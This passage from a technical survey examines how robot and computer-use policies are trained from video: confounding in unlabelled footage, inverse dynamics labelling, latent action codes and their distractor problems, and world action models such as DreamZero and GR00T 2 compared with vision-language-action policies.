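| Driver doesn't brake | 30 | 630 |

In these clips, the light turns red 79% of the time after a driver brakes and 5% of the time otherwise. A model that reproduces these frequencies has the lowest possible loss and gives correct probabilities for what the footage will show next. But a planner needs the probability that the light would turn red if the agent chose to brake. Braking has no effect on the light, so that probability is 30% whether or not the agent brakes. A planner that used this model as a simulator to learn how to avoid red lights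 would learn not to brake.

The footage could mean that drivers brake because the light is about to turn red, or that braking turns the light red. The order of events even favours the second, wrong explanation, because the braking comes first. To tell the two apart, researchers would need recordings of cars that brake at randomly chosen moments, for instance on a closed road with working traffic lights. If braking turned lights red, about 32 out of 40 random stops would coincide with a red light, compared with about 12 if it didn't.

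A sharper camera could also help by making the amber light visible, so that a model could learn that red follows amber whether or not the driver brakes. This works only if the footage shows everything that drivers react to and includes some drivers who react differently to the same things. Recording the brake pedal in ordinary traffic would not help, because the records would reproduce the table above.

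Demonstrations by robot operators have a similar weakness. Operators rarely close a gripper unless something is between its fingers, so a model could learn that closing the gripper makes a cup appear there. This may be one reason generated videos sometimes show cups jumping into robot hands.

A policy that imitates people is less exposed to this problem. It has to learn when drivers brake, which the footage shows, but not how braking affects the light. Training it still requires knowing which actions the drivers took.

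### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what somebody will do next. If a block in Minecraft cracks and disappears, the player must have been holding down the attack button, but a policy given only the earlier frames has to predict whether the player wants to break the block.

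The best-known use of this method is OpenAI's Minecraft project, which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe. It had four steps:

1. Paid players produced 1,962 hours of video while software recorded their keyboard and mouse.
2. A network learned from these records to infer the actions. On new recordings it got 90.6% of key presses right, and its estimates of mouse movement had an $R^2$ of 0.97.
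3. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online, kept about 70,000 hours without logos or other clutter, and had the network label them.
4. A policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labelled actions from past frames alone.

The policy learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained a smaller version further, first on videos of the early game and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for useful results. In ten-minute games, this agent made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time and a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. People with the same goal made them 57% and 12% of the time, respectively. An untrained network given the same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward.

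In a test on the early-game videos, policies hardly improved once the labeller had learned from about 100 hours of recordings, which Baker and colleagues say would cost only about $2,000. The agent's practice took much longer, about 1.3 million games or roughly 200,000 hours, which is nearly three times the length of the video. During this practice the agent chose its own actions and saw their results, so it had the kind of evidence that the dashcam clips lack.

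The project shows that unlabelled video can teach an agent a lot about how to act. Neither network learned to predict images, so the result is not evidence for pixel prediction. Baker and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to generative video models, which they thought would yield useful representations and nothing more.

Standard Intelligence has applied the method to computer use on a much larger scale. According to the company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, its labeller learned from 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings and then labelled a collection of 11 million hours. The company trained a policy, FDM-1, on part of this collection to predict the next key press or mouse movement. The labeller processes all the frames of a recording together because some actions have no visible effect until later. For instance, copying a sentence may change nothing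 on the screen until the user pastes it.

In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, policies trained on machine-generated labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus than policies trained on the original human recordings. They improved more slowly on typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The set of human recordings was also so much smaller that training soon had to repeat it.

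FDM-1 also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys, after further training on less than an hour of driving data. At the start of this training, it already predicted the right key out of three 50% of the time, well above a version that had only the company's video encoder. This comparison suggests that some of what the model learned from screens was useful for driving, though the drive itself was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate.

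Smaller labellers are openly available. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes one that infers key presses, clicks and cursor movements from ten screenshots. FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, a hosting page for the model, reports an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1 on 44 clips. This score penalises both missed and invented actions. The model's cursor movements have almost exactly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their $R^2$ is only 0.66, so the distance is often wrong. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* learned from 267 hours of recorded play in 29 PC games. It is part of a project described in *D2E*, where Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose pre-training robots on such recordings because physical demonstrations cost so much to collect.

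This method suits computer use unusually well, because the possible actions are few, the software records them exactly, and most have a visible effect. If a K appears in a document, somebody probably pressed the K key. Physical actions can be much harder to infer, because video only partly reveals force. A labeller also needs examples of recorded actions from the kind of body in the video, and nobody has a record of the muscle commands behind millions of cooking videos. Even with such a record, engineers would have to translate the commands into movements for a robot with different joints.

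For robots with action records, a video generator can learn to label the actions itself. In *Action Images*, Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one to draw a robot arm's movements as coloured spots, from which a program recovers the commands.

### Latent actions

A latent action is a code that a network learns without any action labels to summarise the change from one frame to the next. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) trains two networks together. An encoder $E$ receives a frame $o_t$ and the next frame $o_{t+1}$ and produces a code $z$. A decoder $D$ receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reproduce the next frame:

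$$z=E(o_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=D(o_t,z),\qquad L=\|\hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1}\|^2$$

Here $o_t$ can also include earlier frames. Without a further restriction, the encoder could pass the whole next frame through the code. A bottleneck prevents this, usually by limiting the encoder to a short list of codes. In a game where only the player's character moves, and only in four directions, the best use of four codes is to assign one to each direction. The network can then learn the game's controls without any record of key presses.

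*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) finds this design, with small differences, in a series of later systems. Genie, a 2024 model that generates playable environments, passes the codes to a world model, so choosing a code determines the next frame. LAPA, the method in the 2024 paper *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, uses the codes as labels. A policy first learns to predict the code from the current frame, then trains on a smaller set of real robot actions.

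The method can work with video of people. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) report that a LAPA policy pre-trained only on videos of people handling objects outperformed OpenVLA, which was pre-trained on robot demonstrations labelled with actions. But they point out that earlier successes with latent actions came from footage in which little moved except the agent and the objects it handled.

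### When the background takes over the code

Suppose a robot arm stands in front of a window that faces a street. At each step, the arm moves left or right with equal probability, and a bus passes with probability one half. The arm's movement affects 400 pixels and the bus affects 40,000. Each of these pixels takes a value of 0 or 1. If the decoder has no information about which, its best prediction is one half, which gives a squared error of one quarter per pixel.

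A one-bit code can represent either the arm or the bus. Representing the arm leaves the decoder with an error of 10,000 from the bus, while representing the bus leaves an error of only 100, so training uses the bit for the bus. Anyone who then tries to control the arm by choosing a code will instead switch the traffic on and off, and a policy trained to predict the codes will learn to predict buses.

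This is a more severe form of the capacity problem in the cup and tablecloth example. Making the network larger doesn't help, because engineers deliberately keep the code small. A second bit would let the code record both the arm and the bus, but nothing in the training would show which bit belonged to the arm. Real streets also contain many more moving things than one bus, so two bits would not be enough to record them all.

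Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear networks in which every change adds to the previous frame. If neither kind of change is correlated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of all the changes together, so the code records whichever changes have the most variance. In simulations with eight-dimensional actions, random noise in every part of the image did little harm. Movements by other agents were harmless when they were half as strong as the agent's own and the code had only eight dimensions. When they were twice as strong, they entered the code first, whatever its size.

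The encoder also records how the next frame looks, because the decoder can get anything new in that frame only through the code. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) proved for linear networks that if the background varies in every direction, no code that minimises the loss can be independent of the next background.

They then tested LAPA's trained model on pairs of videos in which two different-looking robots make the same movement. They computed a code from robot A's current frame and robot B's next frame, then gave the decoder that code and robot A's current frame. If the code had captured only the movement, the decoder would have produced robot A in its new position. Instead, it produced an image much closer to robot B. Compared with ordinary reconstructions, the image matched robot A's next frame 7.3 decibels worse, but robot B's only 1.9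 decibels worse.

Lee and colleagues also trained LAPA's model from scratch on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot videos, and tried three remedies. One adds a loss for predicting the recorded actions from the code. Another takes the code from one version of a movement and has the decoder reproduce the other version. The last replaces pixels with features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The first column of results shows the error of a linear probe that predicts the gripper's change of position from the code, where 1 is no better than guessing the average. The second shows the swap test result, where a positive number means the output looked more like the wrong robot.

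| Training | Error in gripper movement | Swap test (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| With recorded actions | 0.120 | −3.95 |
| Across two versions | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 |

All three remedies stopped the code from carrying the robot's appearance, but only using the recorded actions reduced the error by more than about a quarter. That remedy had an advantage because it trained the code on the kind of information the probe tested for. No version of the code predicted the gripper's rotation or opening better than guessing the average.

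Codes learned from features can also make better training targets for robot policies than codes learned from raw pixels. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict real actions for half of the training and latent actions for the other half. They tested the policies on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot has to carry out five instructions in a row. The robot completed all five in 42.1% of attempts with LAPA's codes from raw pixels, and in 77.0% with codes from DINOv3 features. A policy trained only on real actions reached 70.3% with the full amount of training and 57.7% with half of it, so training on the pixel codes was worse than leaving out that half. On LIBERO, an easier set of tasks, the differences were small. The training videos all had action records, so the experiment tests how good the codes are as targets,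 not what a policy can learn from unlabelled video.

### What video alone can reveal

These failures might only reflect the design of latent action models. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) asked more generally what any method can learn from video without actions. In their setting, an encoder learns from video to assign each frame to one of a limited number of codes. With the encoder frozen, an agent then learns by trial and error which action to take for each code.

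Their first result favours video prediction. If the only noise in the images is independent from one frame to the next, like flicker, an encoder trained to predict future frames can recover the hidden state of the environment. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The videos cover every state the agent could reach, and the people in them don't base their actions on the noise.
- The networks are able to express the best possible prediction.
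- Any two different states lead to futures different enough to tell apart.

The amount of video required then grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of a task. In such an environment, the agent needs no action labels. It does need practice afterwards, but the amount doesn't depend on how complex the encoder is.

The second result concerns noise that persists over time and is unrelated to the agent's actions, such as people or geese moving in the background. Misra and colleagues proved that for any method of learning a frozen encoder from video, there are environments where an agent using the encoder falls short of the best possible reward by more than $\varepsilon$, unless the encoder has more than $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ codes. To keep the shortfall within 0.01 in all such environments, the encoder would need more than $2^{24}$ codes, or about 17 million. Neither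 more video nor more practice helps. Yet an agent that doesn't depend on such an encoder can learn these environments easily, and records of actions would make efficient pre-training possible.

Misra and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a screen full of identical mazes, only one of which the agent will control. Video can't show which one it is, because something moves in all of them. With nine mazes and ten possible positions in each, an encoder needs a billion codes to represent them all, while one that represented only the agent's maze would need ten. Pressing a single key and watching which maze responds would show which one the agent controls.

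The theorem covers the worst case and applies only to compact, frozen encoders. A large video generator isn't compact and could represent all nine mazes at once, so a little labelled data could be enough to identify the right one. The theorem doesn't rule out the usual plan of pre-training on video and then adapting the model to a robot. It is a more serious problem for latent-action methods, which depend on a small code. Misra and colleagues say the theorem applies to these methods in general, but expect them to do well where the agent's actions explain most of what changes on the screen, as in many 3D games.

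Their experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. They overlaid ten coloured diamonds on the images of a simple navigation game and two scenes from a shooting game. When the diamonds jumped about at random in the navigation game, an encoder trained to predict future frames did almost as well as without them. When the diamonds followed steady paths, agents could still learn from the encoder's codes, but they did much worse in the navigation game, and larger diamonds made the results worse still. Another encoder, trained to judge whether two frames came from the same sequence, failed completely, probably because it could do this by tracking the diamonds alone. An encoder trained with action labels still worked well.

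### How far a few labels go

The fourth premise could still hold despite these problems if a network can learn from a little labelled data which changes the agent causes. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough for the code to record the agent's actions even when other agents caused larger changes.

Nikulin and colleagues tested the use of labels under harder conditions. They recorded 5,000 runs for each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, and added background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour. They then trained policies on latent actions and translated them into real actions using at most 128 labelled runs, about 2.5% of the data. A score of 1 means that a policy does as well as one that imitates the recorded actions from all 5,000 runs.

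With these distractions, the standard method did worse than imitating only the few labelled runs. Nikulin and colleagues improved it by comparing frames further apart, predicting features instead of pixels, and enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The large code goes against the original idea of a bottleneck, but they argue that an encoder that can't tell actions from background should record both. A probe's measure of how well the code captured the true actions improved eightfold, but the policies' scores only about doubled, perhaps because a policy that imitates such codes has to predict the background too.

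Labels helped more when the team used them while the code was still being learned instead of only afterwards. Scores rose 4.2-fold on average, to 0.44. This method also coped better with unfamiliar backgrounds than an inverse dynamics model trained on the same labels. A few labels therefore reduce the problem considerably, but scores in this test were still less than half of the possible maximum. In a similar test with the simulated cheetah, Lee and colleagues' remedies raised the normalised score only from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

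Labels help less when they come from a different body than the video, as they would if a robot learned from videos of people. Nikulin and colleagues trained on unlabelled runs of three bodies and labelled runs of a fourth. Labels again improved the latent actions, but the resulting policies were no better than policies trained from scratch to imitate the labelled runs, so the unlabelled video had not helped. The networks were small and the bodies very different, so a large model trained on human hands and robot grippers could do better, as the LAPA result suggests.

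Distractions that correlate with the action are harder to remove with labels. The background videos in these tests play regardless of what the cheetah does, so they don't help predict its actions, and training on labels favours a code that omits them. But in 900 of the 1,000 dashcam clips, the traffic light turns red if the driver brakes and stays green otherwise. A code that records only the light therefore correctly predicts whether the driver brakes 90% of the time, so training on labels puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

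Predictable behaviour causes a further problem. If drivers always brake at a visible red light, the decoder can tell from the current frame that the car will slow down, so the code doesn't need to include braking. Zhang and colleagues found that the more closely actions followed from what the agent saw, the less information the code contained about them. They conclude that recordings of experts may not be enough and that training may need more exploratory data, in which agents do different things in the same situation. Such data would also show whether braking affects a traffic light. An agent in a game can collect it just by playing, but collecting it is expensive with robots and dangerous on public roads.

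## Turning video generators into robot policies

A robotics company can avoid part of the labelling problem by recording the actions of its own robots. These recordings are expensive, but researchers hope that a generator already trained on internet video will need few of them. Since 2023, researchers have connected video generators to robots in several ways, and many now train one network to generate video and actions together. Some of the resulting policies can partly do tasks that are missing from their robot data. In broader tests, however, these policies do not consistently outperform the best policies built on vision-language models.

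### From video plans to joint prediction

UniPi, which Yilun Du and colleagues presented in 2023, used two models. Given a picture of the scene and an instruction, a video generator produced a clip of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the robot's actions from the clip. Only the inverse dynamics model needed action labels.

*ZimaBlue* (2026), a report from Joy Future Academy on a robot policy of the same name, lists the weaknesses of such systems. Generating the clip takes time, and the real scene can drift from the imagined one while the robot follows its plan. If the clip shows a cup 3 cm to the left of its real position, even a perfect inverse dynamics model will close the gripper in the wrong place.

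ByteDance pre-trained its GR-1 (2023) and GR-2 (2024) models on video prediction. Each network first learned to predict future frames, then learned to output actions from robot demonstrations, so it didn't need a second model to turn predicted video into actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot policies by Kadam and Parsa (2026), reports that GR-2 was pre-trained on 38 million clips.

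World action models, which predict frames and actions together, usually start from a large pretrained video generator. According to NVIDIA's blog post on these models, they were a small subfield in October 2025, but within months new papers were appearing almost daily.

### How DreamZero controls a robot

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, which NVIDIA built from a 14-billion-parameter version of the Wan2.1 video generator. DreamZero takes in the current and recent camera frames, an instruction, and the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The team combined several camera views into one picture, so the generator needed few new parts beyond small encoders and decoders for the robot's state and actions. Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds. For the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, that means 8 video frames and 48 actions.

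Let $x$ be the frames so far, $c$ the instruction, $q$ the robot's state, $y$ the coming frames and $a$ the coming actions. DreamZero learns the joint probability

$$p(y,a\mid x,c,q)=p(y\mid x,c,q)\;p(a\mid x,y,q)$$

The first factor on the right is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. The second leaves out the instruction, which assumes that a video of the gripper closing on the red mug already contains any information the instruction gives about how to move.

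UniPi had a separate model for each factor, while DreamZero trains one network for both. It uses the same flow-matching loss as a video generator, but adds the clean actions $a_0$ and their noise $a_1$, mixed in the same proportion $\tau$ as the video code. Apart from a weighting by noise level, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_\tau,a_\tau,\tau,x,c,q)-(z_1-z_0,\;a_1-a_0)\big\|^2$$

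After the robot moves, DreamZero replaces the generated frames in the network's memory with real camera frames. If each prediction misplaced the gripper by 1 cm, a generator that continued its own video could be 10 cm off after ten predictions, whereas DreamZero starts each prediction from the gripper's actual position. This correction can't help if the robot does damage within a single prediction, such as by knocking over a glass.

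The first version took 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, so a robot that waited for each result would have stood still more than three quarters of the time. The team had the robot keep carrying out its previous actions while the network computed new ones. They also divided the work between two processors, used less precise numbers, and reused earlier results so that the network ran on only 4 of the 16 denoising steps.

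Another version, DreamZero-Flash, learns to output clean actions while the video is still mostly noise, so it needs only one step. Together, all the changes to the computation made it 38 times faster, at about 150 milliseconds per prediction. Using one step instead of four reduced DreamZero's average progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, while DreamZero-Flash averaged 74% with one step.

### Tasks missing from the robot data

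Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating the AgiBot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The operators did long sequences of varied chores instead of repeating a few tasks. In shorter training runs, models trained on such varied data made 50% progress on easy pick-and-place tasks, compared with 33% for models trained on the same number of hours of repetitive data.

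The team then tested the robot in new places on ten tasks that were not in these recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, DreamZero averaged 39.5% progress, compared with 16.3% for the best vision-language-action model. DreamZero's results varied widely by task, with 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% for shaking hands.

All models used the same robot and tasks, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. Versions of these two models with no earlier robot training made less than 1% progress. The 16.3% came from a version that had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, so DreamZero did better with less robot data.

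Size doesn't explain the gap between DreamZero and its rivals, though DreamZero was much larger. On easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero made 21% progress with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion, while vision-language-action models of the same sizes made none. The team also matched the number of training steps and the examples per step, but not the computation, since DreamZero has to process video at every step. It is also unclear whether the rivals' training method suited this data, since they scored zero on such simple tasks.

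A second version of DreamZero, trained on DROID for the single-armed Franka robot, made 49% progress on 20 unfamiliar tasks, compared with 33% for π0.5 and 31% for GR00T N1.6. Out of 40 attempts each, DreamZero completed 9, GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3. Differences that small could be due to chance.

DreamZero's advantage also shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. After further training on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations per task, it folded shirts and cleared tables about as well as the pretrained baselines, and clearly beat them only at packing fruit.

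Most of DreamZero's failures began in the generated video, which the robot then followed. A generator's physical mistakes, like those in FlipTest, can therefore turn into wrong movements. Ye and colleagues conclude that better generators will make better policies, which is consistent with the performance gap between their 5- and 14-billion-parameter models.

Because the video part of the loss doesn't need actions, DreamZero can also learn from videos of people and other robots. The team filmed 12 minutes of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks and 20 minutes of another two-armed robot, the YAM, doing the same tasks. They mixed each set with the original data and trained DreamZero further, using only the video loss on the new recordings. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and to 55.4% with the robot video.

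These gains are promising but uncertain. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, and the baseline was the model before this further training, so some of the improvement could come simply from training longer. The new videos also showed the same tasks used in the test. The result is therefore evidence that the model can learn a task by watching it, which is a narrower ability than learning to act from general video.

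In another experiment, DreamZero adapted from the AgiBot robot to the YAM robot using 30 minutes of recordings with actions, and could then follow instructions about unfamiliar objects such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, so this is an easy test of the premise that a model needs little data to apply what it learned from video to a new robot.

### Robustness to changed scenes

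A vision-language-action model starts from a vision-language model. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a video generator is a better starting point because it gives the policy prior knowledge of how scenes evolve. If so, policies built from video generators, called world action models, should cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two simulated environments by changing one aspect of each scene at a time. The table compares the success rates of π0.5 and the best world action model in each environment.

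| Change | LingBot-VA, RoboTwin | π0.5, RoboTwin | Cosmos-Policy, LIBERO | π0.5, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 78.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Camera position | 28.9 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 36.2 | 27.6 | 63.3 | 77.5 |
| Wording of the instruction | 87.3 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 89.0 | 49.6 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Background | 91.3 | 71.7 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| Image noise | 80.9 | 64.9 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
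| Extra objects | 87.9 | 56.8 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Overall | 74.2 | 58.6 | 82.2 | 85.7 |

LingBot-VA's overall lead of 15.6 points on RoboTwin is weak evidence of robustness, because it already led by 13.7 points under unchanged conditions. The world action models performed well when lighting changed or noise was added, but much worse when the camera or the robot's starting pose moved. *OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports this pattern. Training on internet video evidently does little to make a policy robust to changes in the geometry between camera and robot.

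Within each environment, all policies controlled the same simulated robot, but they differed in model size and pre-training data. π0.5 had trained on varied data from many robots and the web. Cosmos-Policy, a fine-tuned version of one of NVIDIA's Cosmos generators, had no such robot pre-training and is smaller (2.0 billion parameters against 3.4 billion), yet it came within 3.5 points of π0.5. This is good evidence that video pre-training can replace a lot of robot data. However, the world action models were slower, taking from 300 milliseconds to 5.2 seconds per prediction, compared with 63 milliseconds for π0.5.

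*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared StarVLA, a vision-language-action model, with Fast-WAM, a world action model. Neither was pre-trained on robot data, which removes one of the main differences in the previous comparison, though their designs still differed. Fast-WAM did better under the conditions it had trained on, but in the changed LIBERO scenes StarVLA succeeded in 74.1% of attempts and Fast-WAM in 51.5%.

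The OpenWAM team suggests that errors accumulate over the predicted frames in unfamiliar scenes, and that codes made to reconstruct pixels are especially sensitive to camera position and noise. Fast-WAM, which uses such codes, scored 16.4% with a moved camera and 37.7% with noise. Being-H0.7, which uses features from V-JEPA 2.1, scored 82.0% and 93.5%, but it had also trained on far more robot data. Cosmos-Policy, which was adapted from a video generator, scored 75.8% and 92.7%, so policies of this kind need not have this weakness.

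The ranking changed again on a real Franka arm. The team's own world action model, OpenWAM-α, succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts at six tasks such as stacking blocks and hanging objects on hooks. LingBot-VA succeeded in 93 and π0.5 in 66. The models used the same robot and tasks but differed in pre-training data and size.

Success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that, in simulation, world action models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less. It describes the evidence as associative, so the difference may not come from predicting the future.

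### Strong policies without a video generator

Microsoft's *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest evidence that a good policy doesn't need a video model. It joins a small vision-language model to a transformer that outputs actions, for a total of 2.4 billion parameters, and doesn't predict future frames or features. One action prediction takes 93 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

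The team focused on the training data. It collected 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations and converted the movements to coordinates relative to the camera, so that data from different robots would be consistent. It also added hand movements from first-person videos and examples computed from 24 million still images. To make the image examples, software places a virtual robot arm in a photograph, chooses an object, and uses the scene's geometry to calculate how the gripper should reach it. These examples teach where to move but contain no information about contact or what happens afterwards.

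The next table gives success rates from Liang and colleagues' paper. For RoboTwin, the policies trained only on tidy scenes and were tested in randomised ones. RoboDojo is a harder set of two-arm tasks.

| Policy | Type | Parameters (billions) | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, randomised | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT2 | vision-language-action | 2.4 | 94.6 | 74.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | vision-language-action | 4.9 | 89.0 | 69.4 | not given |
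| π0.5 | vision-language-action | 3.4 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 6.9 |
| InternW0-Δ | hybrid with video features | 8.6 | 92.8 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| UniWAM | world action model | 8.2 | 92.6 | 68.3 | not given |
| OpenWAM-α | world action model | 6.2 | 69.2 | 48.7 | 11.9 |

VPP2, a model with 19.1 billion parameters, outperformed CogACT2 on RoboDojo, reaching 32.3%. Judging by its name, VPP2 is a successor to Video Prediction Policy, which used a video generator.

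The policies in each column controlled the same simulated robots on the same tasks, but their sizes and pre-training data differed, and some scores come from the rivals' own reports. The results show that a policy with plenty of well-prepared robot data can perform well without a video generator. Whether video helps when such data are scarce remains open, because CogACT2 had almost 20 times as many hours of robot demonstrations as DreamZero. The benchmarks also mostly test familiar kinds of movement in changed scenes, while DreamZero's largest claimed advantage is in movements its robot data lacked.

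Robot policies built from video generators also compete with general-purpose models. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks, about twice VPP2's success rate, although the test conditions may have differed. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another benchmark, RoboLab-120, but took 18.56 seconds per inference, far too slow to catch a slipping cup.

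### More human video

If video pre-training makes these policies general, more video should make them better. *ZimaBlue* tested this by measuring a real robot's success rate on tasks absent from its training data.

| Training data | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours, including other robots | 46.1% |
| The same kinds of robot data, plus 60,000 hours of video | 66.9% |
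| The same kinds of robot data, plus 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

The first step adds robot recordings with actions, and the second introduces a new kind of data. Only the last step changes the amount of video alone, and doubling it added 10.9 points. Most of the video is first-person footage of people working with their hands. *ZimaBlue* argues that ordinary internet video is less suitable because it includes animation, special effects and cuts. These results therefore support training on video of skilled handling more than training on video in general.

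Dyna Robotics went further with Dyna-2, a world action model pre-trained on up to a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. The company trained it on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. As gmagazine reports, each larger set contained the smaller ones and had the same mix of sources, which makes the comparison much cleaner than ZimaBlue's. The error on human recordings held back from training followed a power law in the amount of data $D$:

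$$\text{error}=0.0691\,D^{-0.018}$$

The exponent is so small that ten times as much video lowers the error by only 4%, and a thousand times as much by 12%. Task performance improved far more. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, after the same model had also trained on robot data, its average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53% across the four video dataset sizes. The success rate for turning a key in a lockbox was zero with up to 100,000 hours of video and 90% with a million.

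This pattern fits the earlier point that a rare but important fact hardly affects an average loss. It also means that Dyna-2's scaling law, which describes the error, can't predict when a robot will learn a given task. The four task scores are too few to establish a separate scaling law for task performance.

Dyna-2 could control a robot to some extent before it had seen any robot data, and its scores on 39 tasks improved with more video. The training included an action loss as well as a video loss, so the network must have learned its actions from human movements. The result therefore doesn't show that predicting frames alone teaches a robot to act.

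### GR00T 2 and current practice

NVIDIA has moved its line of robot models from the vision-language-action design to the world action model. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports that the company's chief executive previewed GR00T N2, which is based on the DreamZero research. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*).

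易 reports that GR00T 2 uses one diffusion transformer to predict future frames and actions. Its pre-training data include 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. In a controlled experiment, adding more human video raised average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. Like ZimaBlue's result, this result measures what the robot did rather than its prediction error, although progress gives credit for unfinished tasks.

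GR00T 2 can also learn a task from human demonstrations rather than robot ones. In a chemistry experiment, a robot that had learned the task only from human demonstrations lined a funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after learning from people using handheld grippers. In both cases, the robot still needed general recordings of its own actions.

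For longer jobs, a separate reasoning model plans the steps and checks the results, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements. With this setup, the robot successfully assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts. A faster version, Turbo, takes about 124 milliseconds to predict the next actions.

On 50 tasks that the target robot had never done, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts without demonstrations and in 95% after five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of data. This strongly supports the premise that engineers can reuse such a model with little further training. It supports less strongly the premise that linking video to actions takes little robot data, because the model also trained on 23,500 hours of robot recordings.

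## What a robot policy takes from its video model

When a world action model performs well, it isn't obvious which part of its video generator helped. This matters in practice because generating video takes up most of such a policy's computing time. It also matters for the argument about pixel prediction, because a policy may benefit from training on video without needing to generate finished frames.

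Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Its video model could help in four ways:

- The network may start with useful pretrained weights, having learned from internet video to pick out cups and shelves.
- Video prediction may serve as an extra training loss. While the network learns from robot demonstrations, this loss rewards features that indicate where the cup is going.
- At run time, the network may compute internal features about the future, which the part that outputs actions can use.
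- The network may also finish the video, so that the robot can follow a clear picture of the cup on the shelf.

Researchers have begun to separate these by building versions of one policy that differ in a single respect.

### Familiar tasks

Fast-WAM, one of the policies in the OpenWAM comparison, joins the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 video generator to a 1-billion-parameter action network. It learns to predict both video and actions, but a mask keeps the action network from using anything computed for future frames. At run time, the policy can therefore pass only the current frame through the generator.

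*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with two versions that generate future video and one trained without the video loss. The table shows their success rates.

| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Generates video and actions together | 98.5 | 90.6 |
| Generates video first, then actions | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Fast-WAM without the video loss | 93.5 | 83.8 |

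Yuan and colleagues trained a robot policy, Fast-WAM, with a video prediction loss but had it act without generating video first. Adding the generation step raised scores by at most 0.9 points, while removing the video loss from training lowered them by 4.1 points on LIBERO and 8 on RoboTwin. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without the video loss succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. They concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training.

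All four versions started from Wan2.2's weights, so the experiment can't measure how much those weights contribute. It also tested the policies under conditions similar to those in training. Half of the RoboTwin tests used randomised scenes, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations.

### Changed scenes and new tasks

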